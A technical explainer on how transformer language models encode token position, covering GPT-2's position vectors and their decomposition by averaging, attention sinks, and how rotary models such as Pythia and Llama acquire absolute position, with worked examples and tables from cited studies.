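The six-term formula is exact only in the first layer. By the second, the residual stream at each position is the sum of a token embedding, a position vector, the outputs of 12 heads and the output of an MLP, ignoring constant biases. These 15 parts would give 225 comparison terms and 15 terms that depend only on the attended position. Computing them is feasible, but most can't be assigned to either position or token identity, because a head's output mixes embeddings and position vectors from many positions and the MLP combines them nonlinearly.

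*Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates kernels for later layers by averaging each head's keys at every position over about 500 texts. If the average content is the same at all positions, the averaged keys differ only in their positional part. Averaging leaves a constant undetermined, but the softmax removes it. The assumption of equal average content isn't exact, because the beginnings of texts differ from their middles. Later layers can also represent other kinds of position, such as which sentence a token belongs to. Averaging loses this information, since a token at position 60 may be in the second sentence of one text and the fifth of another. The later kernels are therefore useful summaries, but they lack the algebraic guarantee of the first layer.

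Other position schemes change the algebra. ALiBi and Google's T5 add a number that depends on distance directly to the attention score. In their first layer, position and token identity separate even more cleanly than in GPT-2, because no position vector enters LayerNorm's divisor. Rotary encoding has no position vector to substitute, and the token–token term becomes

e_iᵀ W_Q R_{j−i} W_Kᵀ e_j / (σ_i σ_j)

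where R_{j−i} is a rotation that depends on the distance. Position and token identity now multiply each other inside a single term, so the effect of distance can differ for every pair of tokens. If the model has query and key biases, their product does give a term that depends on distance alone, and the key bias no longer cancels, because the rotation makes its product with the query vary with j. A kernel for a rotary head therefore has to depend on the key as well as the query, although *Positional kernels of attention heads* reports that the dependence on the key is often weak.

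## Following position through the layers of GPT-2

After GPT-2's first layer, attention and the MLP have mixed position with token identity, so an analyst can no longer look up the positional component of an activation in a table and has to estimate it. The usual method is to average over texts, as for the later layers' kernels, but using whole activations. Averaging the activations at position 200, for example, should remove most of what depends on the words.

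*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, by Song and Zhong, builds a four-part decomposition on this idea:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

h_{c,t} is the activation in text c at position t, and μ is the mean activation over all texts and positions. The position mean pos_t is the average activation at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context mean ctx_c is the average activation over all positions in text c, minus μ. The remainder, resid_{c,t}, is h_{c,t} minus μ, pos_t and ctx_c.

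### Two texts and three positions

To see the arithmetic, let each activation be one number instead of 768. (Real activations go through the same steps in every coordinate.)

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Text B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The global mean is 5. Subtracting it from the bottom row gives position means of −2, −1 and 3, and subtracting it from the right-hand column gives context means of 1 and −1. The remainders follow:

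| | Activation | Global mean | Position mean | Context mean | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, position 1 | 2 | 5 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Text A, position 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text A, position 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Text B, position 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Text B, position 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Text B, position 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | −1 | −1 |

The squared entries in each column add up to 28 for position, 6 for context and 12 for the remainder. Their sum, 46, is the total squared distance of the six activations from 5, so position accounts for 61% of the variation. This is a two-way analysis of variance with position and text as the factors.

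A later study, *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024), also averages over texts to get a mean for each position, but puts everything else into a single "semantic vector".

### How many texts an average needs

With two texts, the 61% could easily be due to chance. If both happened to have an unusual word at position 3, the mean for that position would include the effect of those words. Averaging over more texts reduces this error, which shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of texts.

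Rumbelow and Watkins found that token embeddings in GPT-2 small lie a mean distance of 3.39 from the average embedding, which gives a rough idea of the error at the input. They measured this over the vocabulary rather than running text, and the last column below assumes that the error spreads evenly over all 768 directions.

| Texts | Error in a position mean | Error within a three-dimensional plot |
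|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 6,400 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

In the hypothetical helix from the earlier sections, which has a radius of 3 and one turn per 500 positions, neighbouring positions are 0.038 apart. Four texts would be enough to see the coil, but even with 32, the error in the plot would be about as large as the distance between neighbours. A plot can therefore show a clean spiral even when individual positions are inaccurate. The error also affects dimension counts because it adds a little variance in every direction. With 32 texts, it would make up about 4% of the total variance on this helix, enough to distort a count of the dimensions needed to explain 99% of the variance.

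Song and Zhong used 6,400 texts of 512 tokens for their GPT-2 measurements, and Ning and colleagues used 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used only 32 sequences of 128 tokens in models with rotary encoding. Wang used the averages to pick the two most positional directions from a list of ten, and anything from 4 to 128 sequences gave the same pair. Picking two directions from ten requires less precision than studying neighbouring positions, which would need more sequences.

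Using more texts doesn't remove the systematic difference between the beginnings of texts and their middles. If every text starts at the top of an article, the position means for the first few dozen places will partly reflect headlines. Starting each text at a random point in its document reduces this effect. Wang avoided it by filling every place after an opening marker with a random token, so that the mix of tokens is the same at each of those places. However, the model's later layers may behave differently on random tokens than on prose.

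### What averaging misses

The decomposition can be checked at GPT-2's input, where the right answer is known. There, the position mean equals the position vector minus the average position vector, apart from sampling error. The context mean is the average embedding of the text's tokens minus the average over all texts. The remainder contains whatever distinguishes a token from the rest of its text, which is most of what its embedding holds.

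The remainder also includes interactions between tokens and positions. Suppose a head adds 1 to some coordinate for nouns late in a text, subtracts 1 for verbs late in a text, and does nothing early on. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the position means are zero throughout, even though the coordinate depends on position. A milder form of this is common in GPT-2, because LayerNorm makes the position signal weaker when the token embedding has a large norm, and a position mean captures only the signal's average strength. Song and Zhong say that the remainder is not negligible and contains token-specific information, and they leave its structure to future work.

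Averaging by token instead of by text avoids part of the problem. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract a head's mean output for a token from the head's output at each occurrence of that token. They then look for positional information in the remainder, where differences between tokens can no longer be mistaken for differences between positions.

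### GPT-2's position means, layer by layer

On OpenWebText, Song and Zhong find that GPT-2's position means have an estimated rank of about 11, a relative norm of 0.84, and a cosine of about 0.05 with the context means. Each figure is an average over the input and the outputs of all 12 layers. Song and Zhong leave out the first token because its activation distorts the rest.

The rank estimate counts the directions whose variance is clearly above the noise, but most of those directions are weak. The stable rank is the total squared length of the position means divided by the part along their strongest direction. It stays near 2 for most of the model, so the strongest direction accounts for about half of the total squared length.

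The relative norm compares the size of the position means along their strongest direction with the size of the centred activations along theirs. A relative norm of 84% therefore doesn't mean that position makes up 84% of an activation. In the one-number example there is only one direction, and the ratio is the square root of 28/46, or 0.78. In many dimensions, the ratio can be much higher than position's share of the variance. For example, if position has a variance of 10 along one direction and tokens have a variance of 1 along each of 700 others, the relative norm is 1, but position accounts for only 1.4% of the total variance.

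The average of 0.84 also hides a steep decline near the output:

| Layers completed | Estimated rank | Stable rank | Relative norm, OpenWebText | Relative norm, GitHub code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 15 | 2.05 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 13 | 1.92 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 13 | 1.88 | 0.986 | 0.812 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.91 | 0.974 | 0.489 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.96 | 0.841 | 0.442 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.02 | 0.631 | 0.386 |
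| 11 | 9 | 2.24 | 0.480 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.49 | 0.075 | 0.123 |

(The two rank columns are for OpenWebText.)

Through the first eight layers, the strongest direction in GPT-2's activations on ordinary text is almost purely positional. Over the last four, position no longer dominates, and the position means become more nearly one-dimensional. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position once it is about to produce a prediction. We can't tell from the ratio alone whether the position signal shrinks or other content outgrows it. On random tokens, they found that the average activation is about ten times longer at the end than after the first layer, so other content could easily have outgrown the position signal.

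The cosine of 0.05 between position and the context means is below the paper's value of about 0.1 for unrelated directions. Each context mean is an average over a whole stretch of text and mostly reflects its topic. Stretches from the same document have an average cosine of 0.44, against 0.10 for different documents. So position is nearly at right angles to what a text is about. The 0.05 figure doesn't measure whether position is also separate from the content of individual tokens, which is in the remainder.

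Other models give similar ranks but different strengths. The relative norm averages 0.78 in BERT, compared with 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2, neither of which has position vectors.

### Why the spiral is smooth

GPT-2's position means form a smooth curve in layer after layer when plotted along their two strongest directions. The curve persists on different text. On code from GitHub, the estimated rank averages 11.5, and the ten lowest frequencies account for 99.5% of the pattern of similarities between positions, practically the same as on OpenWebText. This agreement is informative in the later layers, but automatic at the input, where the position vectors are constants. The GitHub column above also shows that the curve's prominence changes a good deal even when its shape doesn't.

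Song and Zhong prove that, for such curves, if the matrix of cosine similarities between all pairs of position means changes smoothly as either position moves, a few slow cosine waves can closely approximate it. The smoother the matrix, the fewer waves are needed. With k waves, the error is at most a constant divided by (8k)^m, where the constant depends on how large the matrix's order-m differences become. For m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts this bound to a quarter.

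Smoothness therefore implies both low rank and low frequency, so observing all three in GPT-2's activations counts as one finding. The same difficulty arose with PCA of the input vectors, where a random walk also gave a few slow waves. The theorem does not explain why training produces smooth position means.

Song and Zhong explain the smoothness as suited to language. If the positional part of a head's scores is highest at the current token and changes smoothly, nearby tokens must score almost as high, so the head attends locally without a special mechanism. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the positional part peaks at the current token for over 80% of positions.

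### A model without a smooth position code

To show that smoothness depends on the data, Song and Zhong trained a four-layer, four-head transformer on addition. Each input was a string such as "12345+67890=", with one character per token and numbers of 5 to 10 digits. The model exceeded 99% accuracy on sums of the kind it had trained on. But its position means have breaks where similarity between neighbours changes abruptly, and the ten lowest frequencies explain only about half of the similarity pattern.

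It also failed on shorter sums, with these accuracies:

| Digits | Learned position vectors | Rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 9.9% | 38.5% |

Song and Zhong think the lack of smoothness is probably a basic obstacle to arithmetic. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, since a model that has never seen a sum of short numbers could fail for many reasons.

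The averaging itself may also cause the breaks. The first number has 5 to 10 digits, so, counting from 0, positions 0 to 4 always hold digits and the plus sign can appear only at positions 5 to 10. The mix of characters therefore changes abruptly between positions 4 and 5, and the position means jump with it, even if the model's own position code is smooth. Subtracting each character's average before averaging by position, as Adler and colleagues do with tokens, would help separate this effect from the position code. Either way, the result rules out one suspicion about GPT-2, that the averaging procedure turns every transformer's position means into a smooth curve.

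### An earlier helix in a translation model

*The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) had found a helix by averaging a year earlier. Lu and Guo trained a small model to translate Portuguese into English, with four encoder layers, four decoder layers, 128-dimensional vectors, and the fixed sinusoidal encoding. They averaged the vectors at each position across 1,000 random sentences and ran PCA on the resulting "average sentence".

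At the input, the first 80 position vectors trace an arch, with the variance spread over many components. After the encoder, the averages follow a helix and three components dominate. A second helix appears in the second decoder layer, and the arch reappears by the end of the decoder.

The helices are weak evidence because Lu and Guo did not compare them with other kinds of smooth curves. The sentences they used also differ in length, so the averages for late positions come from fewer, longer sentences. The drop from many components to three is more useful evidence. The layers did more than pass position along, since the code that came out of the model was more compact than the formula-generated code that went in.

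### The break at GPT-2's first layer

The curves before and after GPT-2's first layer are similar, so Song and Zhong used 512 random tokens to test whether the residual stream simply carries position along. The activations after the first layer are on average 10.9 times as long as those at the input, and the cosine between the two is close to zero. The cosine between the input and every later layer is also close to zero.

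The first layer can preserve its input and still produce a cosine near zero. If it adds a vector at right angles to the input, long enough to make the sum 10.9 times as long as the input, the cosine between input and sum is 1/10.9, or 0.09. The original position vector may therefore still be in the stream, but LayerNorm divides it by the length of the sum. A head in the second layer would need weights about eleven times as large to get as strong a signal from it as a first-layer head does.

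The curve that Song and Zhong find after the first layer must come mostly from whatever that layer added.

### How the first MLP rewrites the position vectors

Ran-Milo and colleagues identify a large part of the addition. They define the effective positional encoding of position i as

EPE_i = p_i + MLP(p_i)

where MLP is the first layer's feed-forward network. It is what the network would make of the position vector on its own, with no token embedding beside it.

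In a real text, the MLP receives the sum of a position vector and a token vector, so MLP(p) may not match the position vector's effect on the output. Suppose a simplified neuron outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the position vector alone supplies an input of 1, the neuron outputs 1. If a token also supplies −3, the neuron outputs zero with or without the position vector, and MLP(p) predicts a positional signal that isn't there.

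So Ran-Milo and colleagues measured the signal directly. They computed the MLP's contribution with and without the position vector:

N_i = [e_i + p_i + MLP(e_i + p_i)] − [e_i + MLP(e_i)]

and compared the direction of N_i with that of EPE_i. The median cosine is above 0.82 at every position they tested, and above 0.99 at position 0. Most of the positional signal is thus nearly the same whatever the token. The texts were 300 samples of prose, mathematics problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. That leaves positions 40 to 1,023 unchecked, and the ones they did check belong to the irregular early stretch of OpenAI's position vectors.

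The comparison also leaves out LayerNorm and attention. Including both lowers the median cosine at position 0 to 0.76. This test is possible only at position 0, because the causal mask lets that position attend only to itself, while attention at later positions mixes in information from other tokens.

### The anomaly at the first position

In the effective encoding of position 0, three of the 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean, so the encoding is far from a point on a helix. Dial (2025) had already found in *the curious case of the bos token* that the very large value in coordinate 447 occurs only at the first position and comes mostly from a few MLP weights.

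These coordinates produce GPT-2's attention sink. In later heads, as in first-layer heads, the attention score includes a term b · k_j that is the same for every query, where b is the head's query bias and k_j is the key at position j. The weights that carry this bias back to the residual stream are largest at the coordinates where position 0 has extreme values. In most deep heads, the term therefore adds a large amount to position 0's score for every query. When Ran-Milo and colleagues computed keys from the effective encodings alone, position 0's key was the only one that aligned positively with the bias.

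They then changed one component at a time and measured the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to position 0, averaged over all heads in the fourth to eleventh layers.

| Change | Attention to position 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Put p_1 in place of p_0 | 0.017 |
| Swap the effective encodings of positions 0 and 1 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors of positions 0 and 1 | 0.557 |
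| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Set key weights at coordinates 138, 378 and 447 to zero | 0.367 |
| Set key weights at three random coordinates to zero | 0.563 |

If these tokens spread their attention evenly, position 0 would get about 0.034 of it. Swapping the effective encodings reduces the sink to that level, and replacing the first position vector reduces it further. Which token comes first hardly matters. Removing the bias or the MLPs leaves about half of the sink, so the circuit is the main cause but not the only one.

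Both swaps change the output of the first MLP, after the network has processed the position vectors. The swap of effective encodings measures how much of the MLP's output at position 0 lies along the direction of EPE_0, removes that amount, and adds the same amount along EPE_1. It does the reverse at position 1. The swap of raw vectors follows the same procedure with the directions of p_0 and p_1.

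If the MLP writes little along p_0, the raw swap moves little, so a result of 0.557 is unsurprising. The raw swap also leaves the original p_0 in the stream, because that copy bypasses the MLP, so it can't by itself rule out that later layers use the original vector. The swap of effective encodings is better evidence on this point, because the sink disappears even though the original p_0 remains in the stream at position 0. The raw vector therefore can't sustain the sink without the MLP's version of it.

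### A second position code from attention

The sink concerns a single abnormal position, but Adler and colleagues found evidence that GPT-2 also rewrites ordinary positions. They identified five heads that write a new position code into the stream. Four are in the second layer (heads 2, 3, 8 and 10) and one is in the third (head 7), counting heads from 0.

After each head's average output for the current token is subtracted, a linear function of GPT-2's position vectors explains 61 to 67% of the remaining variance in these heads. In the second-layer heads used for comparison, it explains at most 13%.

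The five heads add a second positional code, mostly in new directions, rather than amplifying the existing one. Ten directions hold 99.8% of the variance of position vectors 8 to 191, and a head that amplified the existing code would write along them. The five heads put between 0.2% and 18.8% of their positional output in those directions, while ten random directions would get 1.3%. This output is about as large as the original position vectors or larger, up to 1.9 times the size.

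Three of the heads, numbers 3 and 8 in the second layer and number 7 in the third, depend on the first position to do this. From at least 90% of positions, they attend to it more than to any other. The value vector there is always the same, so only the amount of attention can carry information about the current token's position. The query contains that token's position vector, and the attention weight on the first position follows it closely, with an R² between 0.91 and 0.996. Each head therefore adds a fixed vector scaled by an amount that indicates the current position.

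A model with only a causal mask can estimate position in a similar way, from the shrinking attention weight on a marker. GPT-2 controls this weight more finely. The weight falls with position in the two second-layer heads but rises in the third-layer head, and dilution among a growing number of tokens could not produce that rise. The remaining variation comes from how these heads distribute the rest of their attention over nearby tokens.

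Adler and colleagues describe the new code as a smooth two-dimensional curve, like the old one. The smoothness comes partly from their method, because they define the positional output as a linear function of the position vectors, and any linear function of a smooth curve is also smooth. The change of directions doesn't follow from the method in this way.

Removing the new code from the five heads' outputs raises the model's loss by 0.0117 nats, or about 1.2% more perplexity. Removing the same 20 directions from second-layer heads that don't write the code raises the loss by 0.0003 nats, and removing 20 random directions raises it by 0.0011. The effect is small but specific, and it occurs even though the original position vectors stay in the stream, so those vectors can't fully replace the new code. Removing the code mainly disrupts the attention of third-layer heads. The loss increases most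 for tokens inside numbers, by 0.028 nats, perhaps because continuing a numerical sequence depends on information about how far along it is.

### Which position directions later heads use

GPT-2's weights give a separate indication that most of the model ignores the input helix. Wang scores how well a component's output matches what another component takes in,

C² = ‖RW‖² / (‖R‖² ‖W‖²)

where W contains what the first component writes, R contains the second one's input weights, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Random orientations give an average C² of 1/768. With GPT-2's position matrix as the writer, heads in the second and third layers score above chance on balance. Almost all others score below it, so their weights avoid the input position directions more than random weights would.

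The first-layer heads are among those that avoid position, which seems odd given the last section's evidence that position determines much of their attention. Wang's summary pools the query, key and value channels, so a head could count as neutral or even as avoiding position if its value matrix avoids position but its query and key matrices respond to it. The scores also describe the connections that the weights allow, not how much the model uses them on a given text.

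Heads in the middle of the model do respond to position, but along the directions that encode it at that depth. Song and Zhong expressed the combined query–key matrix of each head after six layers in the directions of the position means. For many heads, the largest off-diagonal entries are in a block of about 20 position directions. Given this result and Wang's scores, the input helix is a poor guide to what later layers read. A test of whether a seventh-layer head uses position should compare its weights with position means from that depth, because a comparison with the rows of the position matrix could easily be negative even for a head that depends entirely on position.

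The position means also allow a rough version of the first layer's six-term expansion in later layers. Song and Zhong split each activation into its position mean and the remainder, then computed the four resulting parts of the attention score. In heads that attend to neighbouring tokens, the position–position part produces most of the pattern. In induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, most of the pattern comes from the non-positional part, so these heads find their target by matching content rather than by counting back a fixed distance.

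## Finding position in rotary models

Pythia-160m applies its rotary encoding only to queries and keys inside the attention heads, so any position code in the residual stream must get there some other way.

### Rotating one pair of numbers

Rotary encoding splits a query or key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position i it turns the arrow by iθ, where θ is a fixed angle per token. Suppose the query at position i has length |q| and angle α before the rotation, and the key at position j has length |k| and angle β. The rotation changes the angles to α + iθ and β + jθ. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so

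score = |q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)θ)

The positions appear only as the difference i − j. In matrix form, with R(φ) for a rotation by φ,

(R(iθ)q)ᵀ (R(jθ)k) = qᵀ R((j − i)θ) k

because turning back by iθ and forward by jθ amounts to one turn by (j − i)θ.

For example, let both arrows have length 1, with the query at 10° and the key at 70°, and let θ be 30° per token.

| Query position | Key position | Query angle after rotation | Key angle after rotation | Score |
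|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 160° | 220° | 0.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 160° | 190° | 0.87 |
| 5 | 3 | 160° | 160° | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 160° | 130° | 0.87 |
| 105 | 103 | 280° | 280° | 1.00 |

This head attends most to the token two places back, because its key starts 60° ahead of its query and each step back closes 30° of the gap. Moving both tokens 100 places along turns both arrows by the same amount, so the score stays at 1. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. It also proves that random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. These results undercut the common explanation that rotary encoding helps by weakening attention to distant tokens.

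A single pair repeats itself. At 30° per token, a key 14 places back scores as high as one 2 places back. Heads therefore use several pairs with different speeds, usually

θ_m = 10000^(−2m/d) radians per token

where d is the number of rotated dimensions and m runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (57°) per token, and in a large head the slowest turns by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

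Pythia's published configuration rotates only a quarter of each head's dimensions. In Pythia-160m, this is 16 of 64 dimensions, or eight pairs, with speeds from 1 down to about 0.0003 radians per token. The two slowest pairs don't complete a turn within the model's 2,048-token context. The other 48 dimensions contribute a dot product that does not depend on the distance between tokens, so a head can use them to match tokens by content at any distance.

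Google's Gemma 7B rotates every dimension, but training produced a similar split in how it uses them. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of its queries and keys in each of the 128 pairs of dimensions. In every layer, the lengths were greatest in the slowest-rotating pairs, and they suspect that these pairs carry meaning. The fastest pairs mattered mostly in the first and last layers, where a few heads use them to attend to the previous token or the current one. When they stopped rotating some of the slowest pairs in models with 2 billion parameters, performance improved, so partial rotation probably doesn't hurt Pythia's performance.

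A previous-token head in a rotary model needs no position information from the residual stream. The fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns as quickly as the highest-frequency component of the sinusoidal formula, so it can distinguish neighbouring tokens. A rotary model therefore has less need for a precise position code in the residual stream than GPT-2, whose heads have to get position from it.

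### There is no position matrix to plot

A token enters Pythia's first layer as the same vector at every position, so Pythia's weights contain no position matrix to read. Wang makes this point about rotary models in general.

A commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* posted graphs of "positional embeddings" for GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M, and concluded that three dimensions explain almost all of GPT-2's, while the other two models seem to use every dimension. But Mistral and Pythia use rotary encoding, which has no positional embeddings to graph. Their graphs most likely show token embeddings, which do spread over nearly all the available dimensions. If so, the commenter was comparing GPT-2's positional embeddings with the other two models' token embeddings.

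Feeding a model the same token at several positions and comparing the first-layer inputs would catch this mistake. In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) ran this check at a large scale on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. They filled its context with 64 copies of one 2,048-token block and compared the last content token of each copy. The embeddings and unrotated queries were identical in all 64 copies.

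The rotated queries did differ, but that difference can also mislead. Rotary encoding moves any fixed vector in circles across successive positions, and a very slowly rotating pair of dimensions moves almost in a straight line. Plotting a fast pair against a slow one can therefore produce a perfect helix that comes entirely from the formula, even in an untrained model. Measurements of learned position codes should use the residual stream.

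### How position gets into the stream

Rotary encoding does not change the values, so position can affect a first-layer head's output only through the attention weights. These weights depend on the distances between tokens and, because of the causal mask, on how many tokens the head can attend to.

The simplest case is the one described earlier, a head that spreads its attention evenly over a text with a fixed start token. If the start token's value is s and the other tokens' values average v, the head's mean output at position i, over many texts, is

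v + (s − v)/(i + 1)

These means lie on a straight line from s to v. The first half of the line runs from position 0 to position 1, the next 40% from position 1 to position 9, and the next 9% from position 9 to position 99. All later positions lie in the last 1%.

This example requires the fixed start token. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* shows that if the values have the same average at every position, uniform attention gives every position the same mean output. Individual outputs still vary less at later positions because they average over more tokens, but this difference doesn't appear in the mean for each position.

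Uneven attention can separate positions even without a start token. The same paper considers a head that attends more to tokens with a high value in one coordinate and copies that coordinate into its output. Position 0 can attend only to itself, however low its value, while later positions can attend to more tokens. If the coordinate follows a standard normal distribution and also serves as the attention score, the mean output is 0 at position 0, about 0.36 at position 1 and 0.97 at position 99, and it approaches 1 as position increases. In a simulation of 10,000 sequences, the output rose quickly and then levelled off, with or without rotary encoding.

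An attention sink can extend the range of the signal. If a head gives the start token w times the weight of each other token, the start token's share of attention at position i is w/(w + i).

| Position | Share with w = 1 | Share with w = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

Several heads with different values of w could therefore distinguish positions at both short and long range. Adler and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that encode position in much this way, by how much attention they give to position 0. In a head that attends locally, this signal soon almost disappears. If the head's weights halve with each step back, position 9 gives position 0 only about 1/1,000 of its attention.

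### Absolute position in rotary attention

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position affects attention in trained rotary models. For each head, they fitted the attention scores with a separate free parameter for every distance i − j. They then added i and j themselves as predictors and recorded how much more variance the fit explained. If the scores depended only on distance, the increase would be zero.

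On 256-token passages from Wikipedia, the average increase across heads was 0.014 to 0.018 in the three models below, with most of the effect at the start of the text:

| Position of the query | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 50–99 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
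| 100–199 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The average in Llama was practically the same on random tokens, so the way articles begin doesn't explain the pattern. The rotation doesn't supply the absolute position either. When Ruscio and colleagues switched the rotation off, the effect became two to three times larger, which suggests that rotation partly hides position information already in the stream.

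Switching off the causal mask reduced the effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the part that disappears to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later positions, and the rest to position information in the residual stream. In the Llama family, they attribute 82% of the effect to the mask in the model with 1 billion parameters, and 64% in each of the models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

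This split is only rough. Removing the mask changes the activations in every layer, so it also alters the position information in the stream, much of which comes from the mask. The figures are also inconsistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, the effect without the mask is 35% of the original overall but 50 to 70% in each layer, and an overall ratio can't be lower than every ratio that makes it up.

A model trained without a causal mask gives cleaner evidence. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compares versions of NeoBERT, a model that reads in both directions, using probes that predict each token's position from its activation. With rotary encoding, the probes explained between 6% and 32% of the variance in position, depending on the layer. In a version that receives absolute position as input, they explained 99% in the first two layers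 and at least 82% in the next three. Haviv and colleagues' causal models had no position scheme, yet by the middle layers, position could be predicted from their activations about as accurately as from those of a model with position vectors. This contrast suggests that the mask is the main source of absolute position in rotary language models, although NeoBERT also has a different training task.

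### From the opening tokens to the whole text

Positional information appears in the first few tokens and takes several layers to reach the rest. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* traces this spread in versions of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The researchers gave each version a different position scheme, trained it on another 50 billion tokens and averaged its activations by position over about 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct means. By the seventh, positions were evenly spread across the whole 2,048-token context. First-layer plots of three larger rotary models, Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B, show the same few distinct positions at the start.

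The researchers tested a version of TinyLlama that could attend only to the previous 512 tokens. They compared each position's mean vector with that of a position too far along for the start of the text to influence, and counted the position as distinct if the cosine was below 0.99. The number of distinct positions grew by 512 with each additional layer. This is the expected pattern if later positions get their code from the opening tokens, because information from the start can move only one window further per layer.

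The researchers also deleted the attention values of the first four tokens and recomputed the means beyond position 256. The cosine between the old and new means was −0.16 in the version without position encoding and 0.84 in the rotary version, so the rotary model seems to depend less on those four tokens. But these means include the average activation that all positions share, which can keep the cosine high even if the differences between positions change a lot. Deleting the values of the next 250 or so tokens had little effect in either version.

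*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* gives a theoretical reason for the early tokens' influence. Rotary encoding can favour nearby tokens within one layer, but with each added layer the causal mask gives early tokens more routes to later positions.

Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on its own token. Ruscio and colleagues found no variation in this activation between prompts that began with the same start token. In Llama-3.2-3B, its length grows from about 1 at the input to 594 within the first few layers, roughly 14 times the length at other positions.

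Models differ in whether this depends on a token's position or its identity. In LLaMA-7B, Ning and colleagues found that the vast majority of vocabulary tokens produce very long activations when they come first, so the model can detect the first position without a position vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, the attention sink is tied more closely to the start token. When Ruscio and colleagues moved that token to position 8, the head that attended to it most gave it 92% of its attention, while an uncommon token at position 0 got less than 5%. The two results don't directly conflict, because activation length and attention are different measurements.

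Huber and colleagues found that the activations of matching tokens at different positions diverged more with every layer of Llama-4 Scout, although their 64 copies began with identical embeddings. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens were mostly the same in each copy, with somewhat different probabilities.

Huber and colleagues attribute this divergence to rotary encoding, but the derivation above doesn't support that on its own. The distances within one copy are the same as in any other. If the copies couldn't attend to one another, rotary encoding would give them identical activations, apart from rounding errors. The differences must come from attention to earlier copies, from rounding, or from some other part of the model, which mixes rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding.

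### Estimating the positional component

Wang's procedure for the Pythia models estimates the positional component directly from activations. Each input is a start token followed by 127 tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. After running 32 such sequences, Wang takes the residual stream at the input of the middle layer, averages it at each position and subtracts the average over all positions:

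Π_t = (1/32) Σ_s h_t^(s) − h̄

Here h_t^(s) is the activation at position t in sequence s, and h̄ is the mean over all sequences and positions. The same steps work from Pythia-160m to Pythia-6.9B.

Deleting the two directions that Wang selected with this estimate largely stops the model from copying repeated text. The choice was clear in Pythia-160m, where each selected direction held at least 16% of the estimate's squared length and each of the other eight candidates held less than 4%. The share expected by chance is 1/768, or about 0.13%.

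These shares don't show that the two directions put positions in order, because Π includes position 0. If the activation there is about 14 times as long as the others in Pythia, as it is in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, it would account for more than half of the estimate's total squared length. A strong direction might then mainly separate the start token from everything after it. It is therefore better to drop position 0 and centre the remaining means again before plotting a curve. The procedure also covers only the first 128 of Pythia's 2,048 positions, so a study of the full context needs longer sequences.

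### The shapes that appear

Ning and colleagues made the same kind of plots for LLaMA-7B as for GPT-2, averaging over the middle layers and 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each. In plots of the leading components, the early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later ones. Plots of the later components show only a shapeless cloud, unlike those for GPT-2.

With some noise and curvature, the 1/(i + 1) line would look like a tail and a cloud. Ning and colleagues say they can't distinguish the effects of rotary encoding in their plots from the way attention outputs converge as the number of earlier tokens grows.

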